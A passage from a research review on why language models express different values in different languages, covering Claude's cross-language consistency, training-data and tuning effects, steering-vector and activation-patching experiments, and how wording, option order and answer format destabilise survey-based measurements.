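On this view, a model with the same values everywhere is not neutral, because somebody had to choose them. Pourdavood argues that Claude's principles come mainly from Western liberal humanism, and notes that an experiment in letting the public write such principles recruited only Americans. Indonesians had no say in either. Fluent language also hides where the advice comes from. The piece in The Jakarta Post contrasts chatbots with Bollywood films, which Muslim viewers in northern Nigeria know to be foreign and reinterpret in line with their own values. Advice in perfect Indonesian gives no such warning. (The anthropologist's own tests of three chatbots are informal, with no counts of how often each gave a particular kind of answer.)

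One argument for expressing the same values in every language is that the person asking may not share the majority's views. A young woman who asks a chatbot whether she may refuse an arranged marriage may be asking because everyone around her has told her to accept. She would get the same advice from a model that reflects the majority. If her freedom to choose matters, it doesn't depend on her neighbours' agreement. Her language also doesn't show what she believes or where she lives. An Arabic speaker may be a Christian in Beirut, an atheist in Cairo or a nurse in Berlin.

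Consistency also makes it easier to hold a developer to account. If a company publishes one set of principles, critics in Jakarta and Oslo can object to the same document, and a bilingual user can check whether the model follows it in both languages. If each language had its own set of values, few people could tell whether a strange answer was a mistake or was meant to suit local opinion. The evidence on flattening strengthens the case for consistency, because a model meant to reflect local norms may well reflect a caricature of them.

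Both sides can agree that a model should know that an open quarrel with one's parents has different consequences in different places. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that a model can predict local opinion without adopting it, so it could tell the young woman how her family will probably react and still support her refusal. It could also ask what she wants before advising her. The two sides still disagree about what a model should recommend when the majority's norm conflicts with the interests of the person asking.

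Using the prompt language to decide which values a model expresses is hard to defend. People who share a language can have very different views, and prompting current models in that language barely brings their answers closer to its speakers' values. A user's description of their own situation would be a much better guide.

### Women's rights and freedom of speech

One survey item in Pourdavood's study states that men make better leaders than women, with answers from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). Claude strongly disagreed every time. The lowest national average is 1.73, which is only possible if at least 63% of respondents in that country agreed.

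If a woman in that country asked whether to run for the local council, a model that simply reflected the majority would discourage her because she is a woman. Few people who favour local values would accept this, and Pourdavood, who criticises Claude's uniformity, explicitly does not want it to endorse harmful practices. Those who favour local values could make equality a fixed limit and let the model adapt within it, but people would still disagree about who should choose the fixed values. It is also unclear whose opinion the model should reflect, since a national average combines women's views about their own rights with men's.

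A model with the same values everywhere would encourage her as it would encourage a woman in Sweden. Claude already comes close to this, giving a clear recommendation in 80% of its replies about gender and family. But a model like this might leave out what is different about her situation. If women who run for office there face threats, she needs to know that and may want help preparing for it, and a model can give her this extra advice while still treating both women equally.

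Freedom of speech is a harder case, because consistency alone does not determine what the answer should be. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests or whether the government should be able to prevent this. In Turkey, 57% of survey respondents said the government should be able to prevent it. The model predicted this answer when asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond. When the question was in Turkish, its answer was that people should be free to make such statements.

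A model that reflected local majorities would support the restriction in Turkish, but its answer would not represent the Turks who disagree. A model with consistent values would give the same answer in every language, but it could support either side, since protecting speech and protecting people from violence can both be presented as universal principles. A model's reasons therefore matter a great deal. In Turkish, the model defended the right to express one's views peacefully, but the question was about calls for violence.

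Where a government punishes its critics, people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they support the right to protest. A model that adopted the majority answer from such a survey could repeat the government's view to people asking whether they were allowed to question it.

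## Why do expressed values change with language?

If a model favours the parent in Spanish and the grown child in English, the cause could be the text it learned from, how its developer tuned it, or what Spanish speakers expect from advice. These explanations make different predictions, so experiments can help distinguish them.

### Five possible causes

A model's expressed values may change with language because its training texts express different values in each language. If people writing in Spanish side with parents more often than people writing in English, a model trained on their texts may do so more often when it answers in Spanish. Replacing the Spanish texts with ones that express different values should then change its Spanish answers. The people who wrote the texts may not be typical Spanish speakers, so even if this explanation is correct, the model's answers need not match surveys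 of Spanish speakers.

Developers also have much more text in some languages than in others. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA 2's training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A model trained on little text in a language may rely on what it learned from English, which should make its answers close to its English ones, or it may answer erratically, which should make its answers unusually sensitive to rewording. Training on more text in the language should reduce both effects.

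A developer may translate tuning examples from English into another language. A model that learns from translated career advice should give similar advice in both languages. This would explain why Aya, and perhaps JAIS, gives similar answers in different languages, but not why other models' answers change with language.

Safety and preference tuning may use mostly English data. The model might then hedge or refuse in English but answer more freely in Swahili. If so, the gap between the values it expresses in each language should grow during tuning and be widest on sensitive subjects.

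Finally, the model may be following each language's conversational norms correctly. Its Spanish answer might acknowledge the parents' feelings at length before making the same recommendation as in English. If so, its manner should change more than its advice, and Spanish speakers should prefer the Spanish answer to a translation of the English one.

Anthropic mentioned the amount and kind of text and conversational norms as possible explanations for Claude's behaviour. Answers alone seldom show which cause is responsible, because several causes can produce the same answers. Interventions that change one possible cause and keep the others fixed are more informative.

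### Changing the training text

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, changed the language of a model's training text without changing its content. They tested mT5, a multilingual model from Google, in 13 languages. The test used 237 sentences with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", which an earlier team had adapted from World Values Survey questions. The answer was whichever of two words the model gave a higher probability, in this example "important" or "unimportant".

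The researchers then trained copies of the smallest mT5 on 2,000 more sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The sentences were translations of the same Wikipedia articles, Bible passages or Quran passages. The Wikipedia sentences changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, depending on the languages, and the religious texts changed between 9% and 43%. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. The test language mattered more than the training language. Answers in Farsi, for example, changed more than answers in other languages, whatever the additional training text.

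The same text mostly changes the same answers whether it is in Korean or Russian. But using parallel texts removes the main reason to expect language to have an effect, which is that Korean and Russian writers say different things.

Comparing the sources is a better test of whether content matters, and the evidence is mixed. The religious texts changed slightly more answers than the others. But among English news sources, Reuters articles tended to change more answers than New Yorker or Fox News articles, although Choenni and colleagues chose Reuters as the politically neutral source. Some of the changes may have little to do with content, since a little extra training on any text could reverse an answer that was nearly a tie. Training several copies of a model on the same sentences, each in a different random order, would show how often this happens.

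Choenni and colleagues also estimated which training sentences contributed most to each change. When training in two languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. The researchers suggest that the meaning of the text might not be the main reason for the changes. The number of sentences mattered more than their language or source, but this number refers to the extra training, not to the amount of text a model has in each language.

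mT5 is a pretrained model and not a chat assistant. Choenni and colleagues cite earlier findings that pretrained models already express different values in different languages, so tuning cannot be the only cause.

*Double Trouble* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on pretraining. The researchers trained 40 small models with the same architecture, training recipe and data source, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They compared models that had seen the same amount of English, then models trained for the same total number of steps. They estimated how much results vary by chance by comparing English-only models trained from different random starts.

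The researchers then measured where 1,000 English concepts fell on 50 contrasts. To give an invented example, the concept "obedience" might lie closer to "burden" or to "honour". The additional language changed the positions of English concepts, and two languages could move the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast.

This is good evidence that text in one language affects how a model represents another. But it concerns only internal representations, and a model in which "obedience" has moved closer to "honour" may still tell an adult to ignore a parent. The effect could come from grammar or vocabulary as well as from what people write. Training one model on Spanish family-advice columns, for example, and another on English columns translated into Spanish would separate the effects of content from those of language.

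### Unequal amounts of text

The evidence on amounts is mostly correlational, because it comes from comparing existing models and languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) covers about 80 models and 13 locales, and shows how weak general ability in a language can hide something else. The researchers asked questions about local culture and questions unrelated to any culture, both in English and in the local language. Here is an invented example of the calculation:

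| | English | Local language | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| Questions about local culture | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

The model does worse in the local language on both kinds of question, but its score drops ten points less on questions about local culture. The local language therefore seems to help it use what it has learned about that culture. The study found such an advantage in nearly all settings, after also adjusting for question difficulty.

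These questions test knowledge, but the same comparison would be useful for studying values. If a model sides with parents more often in Swahili, researchers could check whether it also misreads more Swahili questions that involve no conflict of values. If it does, poor comprehension might explain the difference.

### English-like states inside models

A model trained mostly on English could, in principle, translate every question into English internally, decide on an answer and translate it back. Wendler and colleagues looked for signs of this in LLaMA 2. They gave it a list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with *fleur* ("flower") and a blank. The model's last layer normally converts its internal state into probabilities for the next word. They applied this conversion to earlier layers too, a technique called the logit lens.

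In the largest version of LLaMA 2, the first 40 layers pointed to no particular word. In layers 41 to 70, the most probable word was the English equivalent, "flower" in this example. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers. Most of the information in the middle layers had little to do with choosing the next word, so Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with abstract concepts closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than translating into English.

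Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, draw a stronger conclusion from whole sentences. They had four models write in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya 23, the model with the most training languages, and for 71% in Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English. It appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for small grammatical words.

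They also steered what models wrote by adding vectors to the models' internal states. To make a model write about animals, for instance, they added a vector calculated from texts about animals and other texts. When the model was writing in another language, such as French or Mandarin, vectors from English texts generally worked better than vectors from texts in that language. This shows that English-like representations affect a model's output.

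Neither study tested values, and a model with an English-like state for "duty" may not give duty the weight that English speakers would. If a model made every decision in the same English-like way, its advice should be the same in every language. English-like states could therefore explain why some answers hardly change between languages, but not why others change. Those changes could come from the part of the internal state that differs by language. Schut and colleagues found such a part in their vectors, alongside a part that the languages share.

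Aya is also a problem for the idea that English-like processing makes a model's answers uniform. It showed the least of it in this study, but in UniVaR its answers were unusually similar across languages. (The two studies may have used different versions of Aya.)

Some researchers infer from models' answers alone that the models rely on English internally. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tests whether models can predict emotional reactions that differ between cultures. Prompting models in the same language as the data did not reliably improve their results, and Gemma 3 scored only 30.46% with Japanese prompts and Japanese data that included images. The researchers suggest that models may rely on English internally. But Gemma 3 could also have scored this low because the Japanese questions were harder or because it understood Japanese instructions less well.

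*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that GPT and DeepSeek each differed significantly between English and Chinese on two of Hofstede's dimensions, but that most other comparisons showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that models may express one common profile regardless of the user's background. The lack of significant differences would also be expected if the models were tuned on translated data, or if the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

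Models that write out their reasoning before they answer allow a more direct test. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) controls the language of that reasoning by starting it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language. The question and the final answer stay in English. A researcher could adapt this method by asking the career question in Spanish and making the model reason in Spanish in one condition and in English in the other. If the advice changed, the language of the reasoning would be part of the cause.

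### How the prompt language reaches the answer

The prompt language can also be a clue to where the user lives, but it does not always bring out a model's local knowledge. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

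The researchers tested this clue inside Gemma 2 with a method called activation patching. They asked the model in English to choose a common name "here", either (1) George or (2) Sergey. They then asked the same question in Russian, with the options labelled A and B, and copied the internal state from one layer of the Russian run into the English run. When the state came from certain middle layers, the model became more likely to answer "2", for Sergey. A state containing only a finished answer would have made the model produce a letter, so something else in the Russian state had changed which name it chose.

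Stating the user's country had a stronger effect at the same layers. The team calculated the average difference between internal states with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and added this vector to prompts that did not mention a country. The table shows how often the model gave the local answer:

| | Language only | With the vector | Country stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
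| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The patching experiment is the most direct evidence that a model can infer a culture from the prompt language and change its answer accordingly. But choosing the name Sergey over George doesn't involve values. The vector also helped much less on CulturalBench, which covers a wider range of cultural facts, than on names and cities. Veselovsky and colleagues could test whether the same process affects values by copying the internal state from a Russian version of the career question into an English one and checking whether the model's advice changes.

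### Directions for value concepts

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) examined concepts related to values in 16 languages: commonsense morality, deontology (duties), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. It covered three model families: LLaMA 2, trained mostly on English; Qwen, trained mostly on Chinese and English; and BLOOMZ, whose training data was more balanced and only 30% English.

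Each concept's vector comes from pairs of contrasting texts, much like the C-Voices vectors. In an invented example for duty, one text is "I promised to drive my mother to hospital, so I should leave now", and the other ends "so I should finish my game first". The vector is the average difference between the model's internal states at the end of the two texts in each pair.

Researchers tested the vector on new pairs of texts by multiplying it with the model's state for each text, number by number, and adding up the results. The vector was correct on a pair if the dutiful text got the higher total, so guessing would be right half the time. Even for the smallest model, accuracy was above 65% in every language in its training data, and for the largest BLOOMZ it was above 81% in most of them.

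The researchers then tested one language's vector on another language's pairs. They counted a transfer as successful if the first language's vector did at least as well as the second language's own. In an invented example, the English vector is right on 82% of Finnish pairs and the Finnish vector on 78%, so the concept transfers from English to Finnish. It doesn't transfer from Finnish to English, because the Finnish vector is right on 80% of English pairs and the English vector on 90%.

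In LLaMA 2 and Qwen, concepts mostly transferred from languages with a lot of training text to languages with less. BLOOMZ showed more transfer in both directions, except for languages with extremely little text. Part of this pattern may be due to measurement, because a model that understands Finnish poorly will produce a less accurate Finnish concept vector, which a good English one can easily outperform. However, differences in accuracy reportedly do not fully explain the pattern.

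In LLaMA 2, the English vectors also pointed in a different direction from those of the other languages, which resembled one another. Machine translation cannot be the whole explanation, even though only the English texts were originals, because the researchers used the same translations for BLOOMZ, where English resembled the other well-represented languages. Each language's share of the training text is a plausible cause, but the three model families also differ in their developers and tuning.

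Xu and colleagues show that models can distinguish a dutiful act from an undutiful one in many languages, but not how much weight the models give to duty. A model could recognise family duty equally well in Spanish and English and still rank it above other values only in Spanish. The researchers deliberately left cultural differences in values to future work.

### Moving a model along the Inglehart–Welzel axes

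In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) measured models' choices between values and tried to change them. They chose five World Values Survey questions for each axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn them into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. In one dilemma, based on a question about how important religion is, the model must decide whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.

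The model has to choose A or B, but the researchers don't wait for it to write a letter. They read the scores that it gives to the two letters just before it answers, and calculate

P = exp(*z*₊) / [exp(*z*₊) + exp(*z*₋)],

where *z*₊ is the score for the secular-rational or self-expression option and *z*₋ the score for its opposite. Scores of 2 and 1 would give a probability of 73%. The team assigned the letters at random, so that a preference for "A" would not look like a value. Averages over many dilemmas then place the model on the map.

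In a check with 65 Vietnamese respondents, direct survey answers were significantly related to choices in the matching dilemmas for six of the ten questions. For one of these six, on trust, the correlation was negative (−0.30), which suggests that more trusting people tended to choose the less trusting options.

Dang and colleagues steered three small models by calculating a vector for each axis from half of the dilemmas, much as in C-Voices, and adding it to four layers. They tested the effect on the other half. Combining the vector with a description of a typical person from a country, based on that country's survey answers, worked best overall. Qwen's distance from India on the map fell from 3.59 to 0.63, while Llama's fell only from 2.45 to 1.86. The description contains much of what the model is supposed to reproduce, but it did little for Llama without the vector.

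The vectors moved the models along both axes, not only the intended one. The researchers measure this by dividing movement on the other axis by movement on the intended one. If a vector meant to make a model more secular-rational moves it 0.50 in that direction and 0.40 towards self-expression, the ratio is 0.8. With the vectors alone, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen.

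Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated across countries (0.474), so models may have learned a connection that exists between societies. This is possible, but their experiment does not test it. If both axes are in standard deviations, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average about half a unit higher on the other. The models moved more than that. The models' ratio also varied by subject, and for Llama it was 0.52 in legal dilemmas and 0.81 in those about work.

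The dilemmas could be another reason. Those about homosexuality belong to one axis and those about abortion to the other, but both offer a permissive option and a restrictive one. Each vector may therefore include a general preference for permissive choices. The researchers could test this by removing the part the two vectors share and checking whether each still shifts responses along its own axis.

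The dilemmas are in English, so this study cannot show why values change with the prompt language. It does suggest that a single cause could change several values at once. If a Spanish prompt shifted a model's internal state in a direction similar to one of these vectors, the model's answers about religion, authority and homosexuality could change together. Comparing the model's internal states for Spanish and English versions of the same dilemmas would show whether this happens.

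### Tuning and conversational norms

The evidence on tuning is less direct than the evidence on training text. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through tuning and finds that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, generally establishes its values, and that later preference tuning rarely changes them much. Because the study varied the data and the training methods, its evidence is experimental, but it concerns stages of training rather than languages. If the same holds across languages, the language and origin of the example answers should affect expressed values more than the language of the preference data does.

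The experiment with Phi-2 and Chinese answers suggests that preference tuning can still have an effect when the preferred and rejected answers differ enough. *Value Drifts* also reports that different preference-tuning methods produced different values from the same data. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA 2's chat models refused harmful requests less consistently in other languages than in English. We would expect this from mostly English safety tuning, but weaker comprehension of the other languages could also contribute.

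Aya's answers may be similar across languages because it was tuned on translated data, but the evidence for this is only correlational. Researchers could test this directly by tuning one copy of a model on translated examples and another on examples written by native speakers. A third copy tuned only on English examples would also show the effect of English-only tuning.

The explanation based on conversational norms is harder to test because it includes a claim about what is appropriate. In Wedgwood and colleagues' survey experiment, models' answers moved only slightly and inconsistently towards local opinion, which counts against the idea that models generally adapt correctly to a language's speakers. But people can disagree with a model's opinions and still find its manner natural. Researchers could show Spanish speakers two replies to the career question that make the same recommendation,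 one written directly in Spanish and one carefully translated from the model's English reply. They could then ask which reply the speakers would rather receive from an adviser.

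## How stable are the measurements?

A difference between two languages counts as a language effect only if it is larger than the variation produced within one language by repeating the question, rewording it, reordering the options or changing the reply format.

### A difference that disappears

In the earlier example, a model sides with the grown child about a career in 70 of 100 English answers and 50 of 100 Spanish ones. A researcher now writes four more versions of the question in each language, such as "Ought a grown son or daughter to take up the career their parents want?", and asks the model each version 100 times. All the numbers are invented.

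| | English | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 70 | 50 |
| Rewording 1 | 52 | 63 |
| Rewording 2 | 58 | 57 |
| Rewording 3 | 49 | 66 |
| Rewording 4 | 61 | 54 |
| Average | 58 | 58 |

The 20-point gap disappears in the averages. The original question happened to use the wording that favoured the child most in English and least in Spanish. Asking it 10,000 times would only have made the estimates of 70 and 50 more precise, without revealing the effect of the wording.

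In the table, the standard deviation across wordings is 8.2 points in English and 6.5 in Spanish. With five wordings per language, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(8.2²/5 + 6.5²/5), or 4.7 points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to the choice of wording. Twenty wordings per language would lower that threshold to about 5 points.

Repeating a question adds especially little information at temperature 0. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) put 225 dilemmas to twenty models, in most cases 30 times each. A model's repeated answers were so similar that 6,750 responses typically gave about as much information as 225 independent ones.

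The order of the options needs to be varied, as the wording does. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, LLaMA-30B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were evenly spread over four letters. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. If a model favours A more strongly in Spanish than in English, whichever value option A represents will look more important in Spanish. Asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias from a two-option dilemma, but doubles the number of queries.

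### A Spanish effect that came from the English wording

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) ran such checks on the Political Compass in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The test uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Five models took the official English, Spanish and French versions four times each. The researchers then tried new machine translations into Spanish and French, and versions in all three languages reworded by translating the text into German and back.

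The table shows how far some models' scores shifted from their English scores, on axes that run from −10 to 10. Positive numbers are shifts to the right or towards authoritarianism.

| | Official version | New translation | Reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish, economic | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, French, social | +4.18 | +3.49 | +3.82 |
| GPT-4o, French, social | −2.41 | −2.00 | −2.42 |
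| Mistral Large, Spanish, economic | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish, economic | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |

GPT-3.5's economic shift in Spanish vanished when the researchers reworded the questions, even though it had been more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs and had grown slightly with the new translation. The likely reason is that rewording moved the English score to the right. That would explain why the Spanish and French scores both moved about 2.2 points to the left relative to English, while the gap between them barely changed (−2.66 before rewording and −2.63 after). Levy Yeyati and colleagues also report that rewording moved four models' English economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

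Rewording the test can also make a difference between languages appear. Qwen-2.5's economic score was identical in English and Spanish on the official test but differed by 1.47 points after rewording. A study that finds no effect of language therefore needs the same checks as one that finds an effect. By contrast, the two shifts in social scores in French kept their direction and most of their size in all three versions of the test.

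These checks used only one reworded version per language, so the researchers could not average over wordings, and translating a statement through German may change its meaning. They also tried a second political test, on which GPT-3.5's economic shift in Spanish again did not appear. Only Mistral Large moved reliably to the left in Spanish on both tests.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that screened fifteen models and kept the six whose answers were robust. Differences between five Western European languages were negligible, except on a few policy issues. Some reported language effects may be instability in the models' answers, though the screening may also have removed the models that were most sensitive to language.

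### *Randomness, Not Representation*

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind survey studies of cultural alignment: that results stay stable when the presentation changes, that they extend to other issues, and that prompts can reliably make a model answer like people from a particular culture. The experiments covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They did not compare languages, but they show how much factors other than language can affect results.

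The researchers tested stability with 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked the model for the text of an answer instead of its number. For example, on a question about how important religion is in one's life, a model that tends to reply "1" will look devout if 1 means "very important" and secular if 1 means "not at all important".

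With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the results by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so a model could reach 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. Reversing the answers alone can produce an effect of that size, which would look like a cultural difference if it appeared between languages.

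A less direct test used job applications. GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models said which they preferred. Asking for a short explanation had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on power distance. Using a scale with four, five or six points had effects of 0.03 to 0.09. (These two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the paper uses different formulas for two conditions and for three.)

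Changing the model's role also had a large effect on some dimensions. Khan and colleagues present this change as trivial, but their hiring manager, unlike their career coach and job applicant, works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". A model that prefers forward-looking letters when playing the hiring manager may just be following the prompt.

To test whether results extend to other issues, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as if they were typical people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then again using only some of them. With one or two dimensions, the groupings matched the six-dimension grouping only slightly better than chance. With most of the six, agreement rose above 0.8 on an index where 1 means identical groupings.

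This is a good reason not to infer a model's whole profile from its individualism score. The same thing happened with the human data, so the problem is not specific to models. Hofstede's dimensions describe different aspects of a culture, so one should not be expected to predict the rest. Each country was also assigned to only one of the five models, so some of the groups may reflect differences between models.

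To steer the models, the researchers told them to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. A prompt optimised by a program, using half the questions and people's answers to them, reduced this ratio to 1.94.

The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are. The human figures are presumably national averages, since the dataset gives only each country's distribution of answers. As in Pourdavood's study of Claude, many individuals would also be far from such averages. A fairer baseline would be how far individuals are from their own country's average.

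Mazeika and colleagues reported, from forced choices between two outcomes, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. In a case study of the neutral option, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whose life it would rather save, for every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but when they added "no preference", it chose that every time.

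The forced answers may still be meaningful even if a model gives neutral ones when it can. It might answer that all lives are equal and still favour some of them when a decision allows no tie. Either result alone would be misleading. Offering a neutral option also affects comparisons between languages. A model that gives the answer "no preference" more often in Spanish will seem more moderate in Spanish, even if its forced choices lean the same way in every language.

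The researchers recommend that teams publish their plans before running an experiment, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result. They also recommend that others try to disprove the finding. They do not conclude that such surveys are worthless.

### Forced answers, open answers and length

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had already examined the problem of forced answers in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found that ten of twelve earlier studies using the Political Compass had instructed models to pick one of its four answers. When they left out this instruction, none of the ten models they tested gave a usable answer to more than 76% of the statements, and four gave no usable answers. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63% argued both sides and 6% were refusals.

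Some of their prompts applied pressure, for example by claiming that the user would otherwise lose their job. This made some models more compliant and others less. A study that uses such a prompt in several languages may therefore end up comparing how well the pressure works in each language.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to take a stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. This one-way pattern suggests a general habit, either of agreeing with statements on a questionnaire or of arguing against them in an essay, rather than a separate change of opinion on each statement.

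Answers were somewhat more stable in free text than in the multiple-choice format. Small changes to the prompt led GPT-3.5 to give contradictory answers on 23 statements in multiple choice and 13 in free text. The researchers recommend using tests that resemble real use, checking robustness extensively, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

These were models from 2023, but format still matters for newer ones. Didenko and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas covering the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. On average, the models chose the secular or self-expressive option 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. The models' ranking was more stable than their scores. It agreed better than chance across roles, subjects, temperatures and the two languages tested, English and Russian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or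 second in every role, but some mid-ranked models moved by 9 to 14 places.

However, a consistent bias towards one option position can also produce a stable ranking. In 129 of the 141 dilemmas that an automatic check could classify, the secular or self-expressive option came second, and the main experiment never reversed the order. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore rank high in every role and in both languages, whatever its values.

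The length of a free-text answer may also affect the measurements. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short decisions with longer answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. It tested five small models, each before and after tuning, on the everyday conflicts in DailyDilemmas.

For the short answers, the researchers treated each decision as a match between two teams of values. If a model decides that someone should disclose an illness, honesty and courage beat privacy and independence. They then used a rating system designed for team games to estimate how strongly the model prefers each value. For the longer answers, they told the model to put the arguments for its most preferred values first, and used GPT-4o to label the values in each argument. They then averaged the position at which each value first appears, with a lower average indicating a stronger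 preference. For example, if honesty first appears in the third of ten arguments in one answer and the second of ten in another, its positions are 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.25.

The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated, and tuning improved the match only modestly. Among the longer answers, those with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other more closely than either matched those with 5. Preferences were less consistent on 63 questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas.

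A weak correlation may reflect noise in both measures rather than a change in the model's priorities with length. For example, if two runs of the short test correlated at 0.6 and two runs of the long test at 0.7 (invented figures), the short and long tests could not be expected to correlate above √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65. Nair and Wang compared repeated long answers and found that one model, OLMo, was inconsistent even there. The order of arguments may also follow essay-writing habits, and GPT-4o's labels add further errors. Still, researchers comparing short Spanish answers with long English ones cannot assume that length makes no difference.

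### Do a model's values fit together?

If a questionnaire measures real priorities, answers about related values should rise and fall together. Rozen and colleagues found that GPT-4's values came much closer to Schwartz's circle when the prompt assigned it one priority than when it received only the questionnaire. They also tried three other prompts, which gave the model an age, gender, job and hobby, a short character sketch it had written, or only a title and surname. The table shows the mismatch with the human layout at temperature 0.7, with a score of 0 meaning a perfect match.

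| | Bare questionnaire | One priority | Demographics | Character sketch | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

With the bare questionnaire, the models' values did not correlate as Schwartz's theory predicts. Their answers to items about the same value were often inconsistent, and GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for close others 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first. The models' answers also varied very little from run to run. Correlations need variation, so a large mismatch with the theory may reflect noise rather than a different arrangement of values. Gemma 2 9B's mismatch was 0.42 at temperature 0 and 0.82 at temperature 0.7.

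Prompts that named a value to prioritise gave the best or joint best match for every model in the table, but they also created the variation between runs. A model told to value obeying rules in one run and seeking adventure in another will rate both conformity and tradition high in the first and low in the second, so the two values correlate across many runs. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) points out that earlier work with such prompts did not examine whether they also make a model's behaviour consistent with the assigned values.

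The method would be useful for comparing languages. If the same prompts produced Schwartz's circle in English but not in Spanish, the conformity scores in the two languages might not measure the same thing.

### Do the answers share one pattern?

Cultural consensus theory, developed in anthropology, tests whether a group's answers share one underlying pattern without assuming what the pattern is. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied it to language models and World Values Survey respondents.

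The calculation starts with the correlation between each pair of respondents across all the questions. From this table of correlations, it derives a set of numbers called eigenvalues, each of which measures how much one pattern contributes to the agreement. The share of the strongest pattern is

λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N),

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and N the number of respondents. Here are three simple cases with three respondents:

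| Correlation between each pair | Eigenvalues | Share of the strongest pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 100% |

Each respondent also gets a "competence" score, which is higher the more closely their answers follow the strongest pattern. The score measures how much they agree with the group, not whether they are right. The consensus answer to a question is an average that gives more weight to respondents with higher scores.

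Pothugunta and Lalor put survey questions to ten models with six prompts each, asking about ten countries. For every country and topic, they compared the models' consensus answers with people's, and how strongly the models agreed with one another with how strongly people did. These are the results for four topics, averaged over five countries with low ethnic diversity:

| | Questions with the same consensus answer | Models' share minus people's share |
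| --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | 88% | +12.1 points |
| Religious values | 80% | +17.6 points |
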